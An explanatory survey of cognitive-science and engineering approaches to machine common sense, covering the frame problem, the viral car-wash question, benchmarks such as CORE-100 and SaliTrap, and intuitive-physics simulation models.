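# Cognitive-science and engineering approaches to common sense in AI

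## What common sense is and the two strategies for building it

Common sense is the everyday knowledge and reasoning about things, places and people that society expects of nearly every adult. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to give it to machines since the late 1950s, but machines still make mistakes with it. A common-sense failure is an answer or action that ignores something nearly every adult would consider unprompted. For example, *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) reports that when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, state-of-the-art language models (the programs behind chatbots) frequently recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

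There are two competing strategies for preventing such failures. The cognitive strategy is to build or train AI using a scientific account of how people, often infants, reason. The engineering strategy is to use whatever reduces the failures in the product, whether or not it resembles human thought.

### The three parts of common sense

The usual division comes from Gunning (2018), in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, which sketched the thinking behind a research programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency. Common sense on this account has three parts:

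- Intuitive physics, a general understanding of how the physical world works. It lets a person answer at once whether an elephant fits through a doorway.
- A basic grasp of people's motives and behaviour, or intuitive psychology. If a city council refuses demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", the ones who fear are the council. Change "feared" to "advocated" and "they" becomes the demonstrators, though the grammar is the same.
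- The common facts that an average adult possesses, such as that polyester shirts do not go into salads.

The permit and shirt examples come from *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus's 2015 survey of the field. Ordinary questions tend to need all three parts together. Answering the car-wash question requires recognizing that the asker wants a clean car, that a car wash cleans the cars people bring to it, and that a parked car stays where it is.

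Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as "the ability to make effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" for practical goals, so a list of facts is not enough. A program might correctly answer whether a grizzly bear outweighs a wheelbarrow and still fail to use an equally plain fact when a decision depends on it. In their view, researchers had spent decades adding facts and had neglected the question of when a system should use which fact. The distinction matters to anyone trying to fix a product, because a missing fact and an unused fact need different repairs.

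### Why nobody writes the obvious down

It is hard for a machine to learn common sense by reading, because people write for readers who already have it. The philosopher Paul Grice described this habit as a rule of conversation, that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Gordon and Van Durme call the resulting gap between the world and its description in text reporting bias. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), they measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, while "was late" outnumbered "was on time" by roughly fifteen to one. Counting single word forms is a crude measure, but no plausible correction would bring the counts in line with how often people actually murder and breathe.

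One list of facts that people almost never state includes that an object cannot be in two places at once, that going somewhere changes one's location, and that nobody can grab what is out of reach. Answering a question about a car and a car wash depends on these facts.

Text does convey obvious facts, but usually indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Text therefore gives a learning system some evidence of common sense, but that evidence is indirect and uneven. Adding pictures doesn't solve the problem as long as people write the captions, because they leave out the obvious there too. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web collection of some two billion images with text,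 describe where things are relative to one another. For example, a photographer might write "at the game today!" and not mention the 37 people standing behind a field.

Writing the knowledge down by hand runs into other obstacles. One is what engineers call the long tail, the very many situations that are each rare but together common. Davis and Marcus imagine a robot waiter that finds a dead cockroach in the glass it is about to fill, a situation that hardly any text mentions and that the robot will hardly ever meet. Broader rules would cover more of these situations, but Davis and Marcus found no general way to decide how broad a rule should be. For example, sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot. The rule could be about pins and carrots or about sharp things and solid things, and it is also unclear what it should predict for a pin in a glass of water.

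### What an action changes and what it needs

Researchers ran into two classic problems when they tried to state everyday knowledge in formal logic. These problems define the difficulty precisely, and the example of a robot making tea illustrates both.

Suppose the robot has two rules about its actions:

- Contents(x, l) holds after Fill(x, l)
- Position(x, p) holds after Move(x, p)

Suppose a robot fills a cup with tea and then moves the cup to the table. If its rules state only what each action changes, classical logic can derive that the cup is on the table, but not that it still contains tea, because the rules don't exclude the possibility that moving a cup empties it. The designer can add a rule that moving a cup leaves its contents alone, another that filling it leaves its position alone, and similar rules for other actions and properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The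 Frame Problem*, which uses the parallel example of painting and moving an object, notes that M actions and N properties would require almost M × N of these extra rules. Fifty actions and two hundred properties would therefore require nearly ten thousand rules about what actions don't change.

The frame problem is how to represent which facts an action leaves unchanged without listing them all. The obvious remedy is to assume that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary, but this default has endless exceptions. For example, moving a cup also moves a spoon resting in it. Classical logic cannot express such a default, because adding a fact can allow new conclusions but never invalidate earlier ones.

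The qualification problem concerns an action's preconditions. To make tea, the robot needs an uncracked cup, a working kettle, power and a tin that contains tea, and someone can always add to the list. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave the example of a rowboat, which can cross a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and compatible with each other. A rule that named every such condition would be almost impossible to apply. His paper *Circumscription* proposed that a program should instead assume that a tool works unless something prevents it, and then that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand.

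In symbols, let A(P) be the known facts and let P(x) mean "x prevents the tea". Then for any other property Φ the program may conjecture:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

If the facts would still hold when a narrower property Φ replaced P, then P is no wider than Φ. If the facts imply no obstacle, Φ can be a property that nothing has, so the program concludes that nothing prevents the tea. That conclusion no longer follows if we add the facts that the cup is cracked and that a cracked cup prevents tea. McCarthy acknowledged that the conjecture is only as good as the assumption that the program has taken all the relevant facts into account.

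The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the technical frame problem, the one in logic, as more or less solved. The philosophical problem, still in dispute, is how any reasoner picks out the few relevant facts from everything it has stored. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no limit set in advance will do, since anything could turn out to be relevant. Another philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, saw a regress, because relevance depends on context and recognising the context already requires knowing which features are relevant. One reply is that people overlook consequences too, so a machine needs only a tolerable shortcut. Fodor answered that this leaves open which facts the shortcut should skip. Fast search does not solve this problem, because a search engine finds every page about bananas and mandolins only after someone has thought to type in both words.

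Philosophers use the term "frame problem" loosely, and Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers many of the objections that now go by that name "merely superficially related" to the original one. The term therefore needs some care when *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a study of how instructions change one model's answers, presents the car-wash question as a modern example of the frame problem. The question contains both classic problems. Walking leaves the car where it was, which is a fact about what an action does not change, and washing requires the car to be at the car wash, which is an unlisted precondition. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* puts the precondition into logical rules from which a program can deduce that the car has to move. The deduction is easy once somebody has written those rules, but it is hard to have the right rule ready for a question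 that nobody foresaw.

### Where the split came from

The formal study of common sense in AI began with McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense*, which he presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958 and published in 1959. It proposed a program, the "advice taker", that would hold its knowledge as sentences in a logical language and decide what to do by deducing that it should do it. Some later projects kept to logic and large stores of hand-written facts, the largest of which is Cyc, begun in 1984. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank instead studied how a reasoner matches a new situation to remembered ones. Their work drew more on human thinking, though Davis and Marcus observe that it rested more on intuition and anecdote than on experiments. Of the five families of method that Davis and Marcus survey, only this informal one made modelling human reasoning a substantial aim.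 Later programs gathered facts from the web or from volunteers, and their developers mostly aimed for breadth. In 2018 Gunning set out two separate routes, a machine that learns from experience "like a child" and a machine that reads the web "like a research librarian".

### Terms for today's systems

A language model is a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It produces a whole answer by repeating the prediction. Pretraining sets the values by having the network predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web, so reporting bias enters at this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, people or an automatic check score the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour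 more likely. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before answering.

The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, including any standing instructions from the developer. A new prompt changes the model's answer but not its trained values. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring them.

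### What each strategy includes

People who call a system "inspired by cognitive science" may mean any of three things, and it pays to ask which.

When researchers say their approach draws on cognitive science, they may mean that the program computes its answer the way a theory says people do. Gunning's example is the intuitive physics engine of Josh Tenenbaum and his colleagues at MIT, which makes probabilistic predictions about how objects will behave. Researchers may instead mean that they trained a network to reproduce human judgements, such as whether a tower of blocks will fall. Such a network need not work like a human mind. Or they may mean only that they used a test from psychology. Psychologists measure infants' surprise when a solid object seems to vanish, and researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the same method to test networks trained on videos of simple block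 scenes. A good score on that test is much stronger evidence of what a network predicts than of how it makes the prediction.

Engineers can intervene in three places. The first is the model itself, through its data and training. Kamath and colleagues found that more data and larger models were not enough to produce the skills that captions leave out, but that annotations collected to teach those skills helped. The second is when the model answers. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, a structured prompt raised one model's accuracy on the car-wash question from 0% to 85%, which is encouraging but covers only one question. The third is the system around the model, where developers can add a checker (a separate program or model that tests a proposed answer or action before it takes effect) or limit the conditions in which the product runs.

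These places belong to neither strategy. A developer can put an idea from cognitive science, or none, into each of them:

| Where the engineer acts | With a theory of human reasoning | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Train it to match people's predictions about physical scenes | Add examples of the cases it gets wrong |
| The moment of answering | Work out which goal would make the user's question sensible, then answer for that goal | Try different prompts and keep the one that scores best |
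| The system around the model | Simulate a robot's planned movement and reject it if something would fall | Block the product from tasks on which it has failed |

The two strategies are thus the ends of a range, and many systems fall between them. Gunning wanted a common-sense service to monitor whether another AI system's actions were reasonable and safe. An engineer could build such a monitor on a model of infant cognition and add it to a product that has no such model. The caption study combines the strategies differently. Kamath and colleagues used Grice's theory of conversation to predict that people would leave position, number, time and negation out of captions, and their remedy was better instructions for caption writers.

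## How common-sense failures arise and how they are measured

### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chat assistants, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away", and asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's assistant all recommended walking. His post drew 943 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Kévin probably didn't invent the question, although *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* credits him with it. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dates his post to 15 February, but *Chatbot in crisi*, an Italian news article about the craze in Punto Informatico, reproduces a post of 13 February whose author had tried four assistants and said that the idea came from someone else.

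In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 of them. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain its reasoning. On a single try, 11 models chose to drive. Opper then asked every model ten more times. Only five got it right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Thirty-three never did, and the remaining 15 did only some of the time. Of these 530 answers, 106 (20%) were correct.

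Models that answer inconsistently are difficult to test in a product. GPT-5 was right seven times in ten, and a model with that success rate passes three checks in a row about a third of the time. A correct choice can also rest on bad reasoning. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, first chose to drive, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it wrote much the same essay but chose to walk every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still chose to walk.

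Many people objected that humans would fail too, so Opper had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements online, put the same two options to 10,000 people. Of these, 71.5% chose to drive, far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. Seven of the 53 models beat that rate. (Wunderlich writes that 48 fell below it, but the listed scores give 46.) The human figure comes from the firm that ran the test, and it doesn't separate people who misjudged the question from people who answered without reading it.

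IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* reports that others blamed the wording. In it, IBM scientist Chris Hay said that the failing models were typically small or had their "thinking" switched off. Opper's results only partly support this. Grok-4-1 scored eight out of ten with reasoning and zero without it. But Sonar Reasoning Pro also scored zero, Kimi K2 Thinking scored two, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of Google's small models, scored ten.

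### How distance outweighs the car

A right-or-wrong score doesn't reveal how close a model came to the other answer. Li and colleagues measured this in seven open-weight models, meaning models whose trained values anyone can download. They gave each model the question with the car wash 100 metres away, added the word "Final:", and computed how probable each answer was as the next word:

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

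This score is the log-odds of walking over driving, so it is positive if the model favours walking, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Six of the seven models favoured walking on all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8, or odds of nine to one to about a million to one. They did little better on two similar questions, about filling the tank at a nearby petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a nearby tyre shop. Across the three scenarios, those six models got 9 of 108 prompts right.

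Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison they did the same with a trip for coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The unstated fact that decides the right answer, here that the car must be at the car wash, is the hidden constraint. If the hidden constraint decided a model's answer, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. The scores in fact came out close to

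s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

where d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant negative number, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. The two curves have nearly the same shape, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The models thus respond to distance much as they would for coffee, and the hidden constraint lowers the whole curve without settling the matter.

Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At 10 metres, its score is +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash, so mentioning washing a car does move the model towards driving. But it only starts to favour driving when the car wash is 2 kilometres away, so it would still advise someone who lives a kilometre away to walk.

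The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which favoured driving on all six wordings. Its curve slopes like the others, but it barely favours walking even for coffee 10 metres away (+0.9), so a small downward shift is enough to keep it favouring driving. Counting only right answers would have made it look like the one model that took the car into account. Its advantage also seems to disappear when it writes its answer out, since it scored one out of ten in Opper's test, though the wording and distance were also different.

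These curves show how the answer depends on the question, but Li and colleagues note that they do not identify the computation inside the model. The car-wash curve might also sit lower for a simpler reason: the word "car" could make "drive" a more likely next word, whether or not the model takes into account where the car must be. To rule that out, a tester needs two questions that differ in almost nothing but the constraint.

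### Scoring with and without the constraint

A model that recommends driving to a nearby car wash to wash a car may do so because the car must be there, or because it recommends driving for any trip. The tester can find out which by asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The model will now recommend walking if its first answer depended on needing the car there, and will otherwise still recommend driving.

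Li and colleagues built their measures on such pairs. Call the action that the constraint demands (driving) the cautious action. Then:

- pA is how often the model chooses the cautious action when the constraint applies.
- pR is how often it chooses the cautious action after an edit has removed the constraint.

Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = pA − pR

It is 1 for a model that always gets both versions right, and 0 for a model that ignores the constraint. A model that always says "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so S = 0, even though it would get full marks on the original question. The balanced score turns selectivity into an ordinary average accuracy over the two versions:

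B = ½(pA + (1 − pR)) = (1 + S)/2

There are two ways to go wrong. Over-activation is choosing the cautious action when nothing requires it, and its rate is pR. Under-activation is missing the constraint when it applies, as in the car-wash failure, and its rate is 1 − pA. Subtracting the balanced score from the usual accuracy gives the amount by which the usual accuracy flatters the model:

pA − B = ½(pR − (1 − pA)) = ½(over-activation − under-activation)

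On the test described next, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, acted on the constraint every time it was present (pA = 1.00) and 18% of the time when it was absent (pR = 0.18). Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced score is (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. Over-activation is 0.18 and under-activation is 0, so the usual accuracy overstates its performance by ½(0.18 − 0) = 0.09.

The figures come from CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios that Li and colleagues checked with human raters. In each scenario, a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", removes the constraint and reverses the action people prefer. Five raters judged each version, and at least four had to agree for the scenario to be included. Two other people compared the versions and had to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. Li and colleagues started with 141 candidates and fixed the rules for inclusion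 before they queried any model. In July 2026, they asked ten models each question seven times, with two labelled options to choose from. The table shows five of the ten models.

| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.055 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 0.043 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
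| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.099 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | – |

All ten models over-activated more than they under-activated, so the usual accuracy overstated how well each one performed. It also ranked them incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.6 is first by the usual accuracy but fourth by the balanced score, while DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The raters' score of 0.867 is inflated, though, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to pick the scenarios and so dropped the ones on which people disagreed.

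Grading can reintroduce the same bias. Many developers use a second language model to grade free-form answers and give it notes on what each question is meant to test. Li and colleagues gave a GPT-5.4 grader such notes, which described the constraint, and it wrongly rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without the constraint. When the grader received only the question, the right answer and the response, its verdicts matched the models' recorded choices on all 480 responses in the check.

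### Which constraints models still miss

CORE-100 is small and tightly controlled. To see how widely models fail, Li and colleagues also wrote a looser set of 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). Each scenario sets a hidden constraint against a prominent cue, such as a short distance or a low price, that suggests the usual answer. The 14 models averaged 84.2% accuracy on the 142 main prompts where a constraint applied. In 19 scenarios written with three cue strengths, accuracy rose as the cue weakened, from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3%.

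HOB is poorly suited to measuring selectivity because its versions without the constraint differ from the originals by ten words on average. Only 4 of the 100 pairs that Li and colleagues audited met the standard they later set for CORE-100. The results of the two tests nevertheless agree on where the problem is.

| Hidden constraint | Example | HOB accuracy | CORE-100 pA | CORE-100 selectivity |
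|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: the object must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% | 0.729 | 0.540 |
| Capability: the chosen means can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% | 0.923 | 0.718 |
| Validity: a precondition fails | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% | 0.995 | 0.781 |
| Scope: the place doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% | 0.996 | 0.782 |
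| Procedure: a step or time window is missing | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 0.997 | 0.717 |

On CORE-100, the models almost never missed a constraint of validity, scope or procedure, but they missed presence constraints about a quarter of the time. Results on presence constraints varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never missed one, while GPT-5.4 got 47% right and Llama 4 Scout 28%. In a scenario about walking across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

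Over-activation rates were fairly similar across families, ranging from 19% to 28%. A developer who sees only the car-wash failure might therefore make a model more cautious everywhere, which would worsen the more common error. Li and colleagues tried several prompts meant to help, but hardly any improved selectivity.

These results have several limitations. Li and colleagues used a language model to draft the scenarios, all of them in English. Asking models to choose between two labelled options makes scoring easier but is less like asking them for ordinary advice. By July 2026, models' training data may also have included the car-wash question, which could raise pA without any improvement in reasoning. Scoring in pairs only partly corrects for this. The figures don't cover models released since then.

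### Why a model ignores what it knows

Punto Informatico attributed the failure to missing knowledge, since nobody writes articles about taking the car to the car wash. If this reporting bias fully explained the failure, supplying the missing facts would fix it.

When Li and colleagues added a clause to each CORE-100 scenario stating the prerequisite, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.97. With an irrelevant clause of the same length, such as one about the colour of the couch's cover, accuracy was 0.81. These results can't show whether the model had lacked the fact or had failed to use it.

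Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, argue that models have the relevant knowledge but that details in the question suppress it, an effect they call salience bias. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The requests include numbers that encourage calculation. A model passes if it points out the impossibility and declines to produce a plan. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, at 54.8%, and MiniMax-M2.7 the lowest, at 8.8%. Pass rates fell as the count of irrelevant numbers in a request rose.

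To support their main claim, that the failures reflect suppressed knowledge, Wu and colleagues took cases in which a model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway. They asked four models about the same facts again, either revealing the trap or posing a plain question without the surrounding task. Each model then answered correctly in more than 90% of the cases. This is good evidence of suppressed knowledge in those failures, but the models had already shown some knowledge of the problem by mentioning it in their first answers. The experiment left out answers that never mentioned the problem, so it provides no evidence of suppressed knowledge in them. These made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and around 60% of several other models'.

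Two of SaliTrap's headline figures also need careful interpretation. Wu and colleagues kept requests on which a strong model had already failed, so 54.8% does not estimate how often the model copes in everyday use, as they acknowledge. They also report that GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing a trap. Their calculation leaves out answers counted as passes, in which the model recognized the trap and declined. Including those answers lowers the rate to about 56%, and lowers Claude Opus 4.7's from 53% to about 17%. Since every request in SaliTrap contains a trap, a model that objected to everything would also score 100%. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary accuracy.

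Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, puts more weight on habit, proposing that a model learns from millions of examples that people walk to nearby places and falls back on this pattern when a particular case calls for something else. BrainBench has 100 short questions in 20 categories, each category built around a particular mistake. Some questions resemble the car wash one, such as whether to walk or sail to the dock where one's boat needs repairs. In another category, someone whose internet connection is down asks whether to google the fix or phone the provider. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 39.7% and 80.3% overall. They averaged 40% on questions in which an object has to travel with the person, one of the two hardest categories. Letting a model reason at length raised the overall score by only about three percentage points and lowered scores in some categories.

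BrainBench is weaker evidence than its 20 categories suggest. Each category has only five questions, and Tang says that any person would find them trivial but did not measure human performance. The paper reports ten runs per question, but it also reports 300 responses per model, which would correspond to only three runs per question.

Both accounts hold that the model often has the relevant knowledge, but they differ on what overrides it. If irrelevant details are to blame, adding more of them should make a model worse, and Wu and colleagues found that it does. If habit is to blame, models should also fail on questions that contain no distracting numbers. The distance curves suggest that both play a part, since a strong cue triggers a preference that the model already has. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), describes the pattern as weak inhibitory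 control, the psychologist's term for the ability to hold back a default response. Among the causes it discusses is training a model to predict the next word, which rewards completing familiar patterns. This link is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it on the car-wash question by changing how a model is trained.

### What a common-sense score predicts

Li and colleagues were reviving an old idea. The computer scientist Terry Winograd wrote the two sentences about the city council and the demonstrators, which differ in a single word. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of such pairs, which they called Winograd schemas. They hoped that a machine could pass only by using its knowledge of the world.

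The hope that Winograd schemas would test for common sense lasted less than a decade. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that a language model fine-tuned on similar sentences got about 90% of the original schemas right. They suspected that models were exploiting accidental patterns in the test sentences, so they didn't take this as proof of common sense. They built a much larger set, WinoGrande, and tried to filter such patterns out of it. WinoGrande became one of the standard benchmarks of common sense.

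A developer choosing a model needs to know whether a high score on such a benchmark means better behaviour on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this with 23 open-weight models. They used WinoGrande and three other common benchmarks: HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene; Social IQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions; and Physical IQA, which asks about the sensible use of objects. They also included a repaired version of each, with flawed questions removed or sentences reworded. They then compared the models' scores on these benchmarks with their results on eight other tasks that require unstated knowledge, such as working out what someone mistakenly believes, recognizing sarcasm or following how objects change during a story.

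The benchmarks predicted two of the eight tasks fairly well: the task about mistaken beliefs and TRIP, the task about physical changes. For most of the others, the link was weak or depended on how Gevers and Daelemans scored the answers. On average, a benchmark and a task had at most about one of their top three models in common, and a typical model moved six places between the two rankings. Benchmarks of social or physical common sense did not reliably predict tasks of the same kind better than they predicted other tasks.

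Repairing the benchmarks didn't help. Three of the four repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception was WinoWhat, a paraphrase of WinoGrande. The models' ranking on WinoGrande correlated at 0.88 with their ranking on mistaken beliefs, where 1 would mean the same order, but their ranking on WinoWhat correlated at only 0.35. The reason for the difference is unclear. Rewording a question shouldn't change what common sense it requires, so at least one of the two versions must also be measuring something else.

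Some of the successful predictions may reflect only that better models do better at most things. A test of abstract algebra, formal logic and college mathematics also predicted performance on mistaken beliefs. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on tests unrelated to common sense, no link between a benchmark and a task remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, though, they could easily have missed a real link. Their models are also fairly old, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and some of the tasks had fewer than a hundred questions. The study is a reason to doubt that a benchmark score predicts how a particular product will perform, but it can't show that such prediction is impossible.

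### Whether people agree on what is common sense

All these tests assume a right answer that nearly every adult would give. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts examined that assumption in 2024, in *A Framework for Quantifying Individual and Collective Common Sense*. About 2,000 people judged some 4,400 claims and predicted whether other people would agree. Plainly worded factual claims about the physical world came closest to being common sense. However, a large group of people all shared only a small fraction of the claims.

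When an AI system is graded against an answer key written by one person, the key may reflect that person's own common sense. In 2026, Tuan Dung Nguyen, Watts and Whiting compared people with language models in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Commonsense Knowledge in Humans and Large Language Models*, using many people's judgements rather than a single answer key. Gevers and Daelemans cite the study as evidence that accepted answers can vary between populations.

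The car-wash question concerns a plain physical fact, yet more than a quarter of Rapidata's 10,000 respondents chose to walk. Trained raters did much better on CORE-100, choosing the cautious action in 96.5% of the cases that required it, but Li and colleagues had already removed the unclear scenarios. They dropped one about passport appointments because the post office's rules turned out not to be common knowledge, and another that wrongly assumed household bleach was unsuitable for a swimming pool.

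Fifteen more candidates failed the human checks even after a rewrite. One was A1-001, which in HOB is the scenario about washing a car before a road trip. If CORE-100 kept HOB's numbering, the car-wash question is not in the final set.

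## Modelling how people predict the physical world

Answering the car-wash question takes very little physics, since a parked car stays where it is. Many everyday physical judgements are harder to reduce to a rule. Someone clearing a table can see that a stack of plates is about to topple, even though no two stacks are alike and few people could say how they know. One explanation is that people run a rough simulation of the scene in their heads. Cognitive scientists have written programs that run such simulations and compared the programs' answers with people's.

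### The intuitive physics engine

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that the mind contains an "intuitive physics engine", something like the physics software in a video game. Such software keeps a list of objects with their shapes, positions, weights and speeds. It repeatedly works out where each object will be a fraction of a second later, rather than solving equations for where everything will end up. The results are inexact, but the method is fast and works for very different arrangements of objects.

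Their program judges whether a tower of blocks will fall in three steps:

1. It makes a noisy estimate of the scene. A person who glances at a tower doesn't know exactly where each block is, so the program shifts every block by a small random amount. It also allows for a slight push, such as a breeze or a bump.
2. It simulates what happens next from that starting point, then repeats the process many times with new random shifts and pushes.
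3. It reads a judgement off the outcomes.

In the simplest version of the third step, the judged chance of falling is the share of simulations in which the tower falls:

P(fall) ≈ (simulations in which it falls) / (all simulations)

If the tower falls in 14 of 20 simulations and the random shifts leave it stable in the other six, the judged chance of a fall is 14/20 = 0.7. Battaglia and colleagues instead used the average share of blocks that fell, which also reflects how bad the collapse is. If half the blocks fell in each of the 14 simulations and none fell in the other six, that score would be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

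To test the program, the researchers had 13 people rate how likely each of 60 ten-block towers was to fall. The program's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. This overstates how well the program predicts people's judgments, because the researchers chose the amount of noise that best fitted these ratings. However, they kept the same settings when they asked another group which way similar towers would fall, and the program's answer was within 45 degrees of the average human answer for 89% of the towers.

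The noise was essential to matching people's judgments. A simulation that started from the blocks' exact positions, with no random pushes, correlated with people's ratings at only 0.64. One delicately balanced tower would have stood, but people rated it among the most likely to fall. The noisy program made the same mistake, because almost any small shift brings that tower down. People were right about whether a tower would fall only 66% of the time, so a program that matches their judgments does not necessarily predict accurately which towers will fall. An engineer who knows the exact positions would do better to leave the noise out, though it is more useful for a robot with a blurry camera.

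The same engine also worked when the task changed. When some blocks were ten times heavier than others, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.80, compared with 0.63 for a version that left out weight. In the hardest experiment, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off. The engine's correlation with their judgments was 0.89 when the direction of the bump was unknown, but fell to 0.68 if the engine left out obstacles fixed to the table.

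### Whether people always simulate

A close match between a simulation model and people's judgements doesn't prove that people reach those judgements by simulation. Battaglia and colleagues tested whether people instead rely on visible features, such as a tower's height, and found that combinations of these features predicted people's ratings less well than the simulation model did. This result counts against the features they tried, but *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that reasoning from rules might be just as flexible as simulation if the rules were general enough.

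People may also rely on memory. In their review *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, who are proponents of the engine, describe a model that infers which of two colliding objects is heavier by comparing the collision with earlier ones. It needed only 50 remembered collisions to match human performance. They doubt that memory could explain judgements about towers, because blocks can be stacked in so many ways and people can judge stacks they have never seen.

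In some tasks people start by simulating and then switch to a rule. When they work out how turning one gear affects another further along a chain, they take longer the more gears lie between, as they would if they were imagining each gear turn. Once they discover a rule that gives the answer directly, extra gears no longer slow them down. Battaglia and colleagues likewise found signs that people use rules of thumb when a simulation would require too much time and precision.

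People also make mistakes that a decent simulator would avoid. Many believe, for example, that a ball leaving a curved tube will keep curving. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues reply that the studies finding these mistakes mostly use abstract diagrams or ask for explanations, which may engage a different mental system. If so, the mental simulator explains only part of how people reason about physics, and a program built on it would not reproduce the rest.

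When people do simulate, they seem to run only a few simulations. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's answers that each judgement rests on three to seven. Someone who ran five simulations of a tower that falls 70% of the time would typically misjudge its chance of falling by √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5) ≈ 0.2. That is accurate enough for deciding whether to steady a stack of plates. A machine can run thousands of simulations and almost eliminate this error, but it will still be wrong if the simulator is wrong.

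### Surprise as a test

A network that learns from video can't rate towers on a scale of one to seven, so researchers measure its surprise, as psychologists do with infants. This test, called violation of expectation, compares surprise at possible and impossible events. Psychologists usually judge an infant's surprise by how long it looks. For a model that assigns probabilities to what comes next, surprise has an exact definition:

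surprise = −log p(what is seen next)

where p is the probability the model gave to that event, based on everything it has seen so far. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and a model gives a 99% chance that the ball will be there when the screen drops and a 1% chance that it will be gone. Using natural logarithms, seeing the ball produces a surprise of −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01, while finding it gone produces −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6.

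The tester shows the model pairs of matched videos, one possible and one impossible, and counts how often the impossible one produces more surprise. Random guessing would score 50%. A video's surprise score may be the surprise at its most surprising moment, or the sum or average over all moments.

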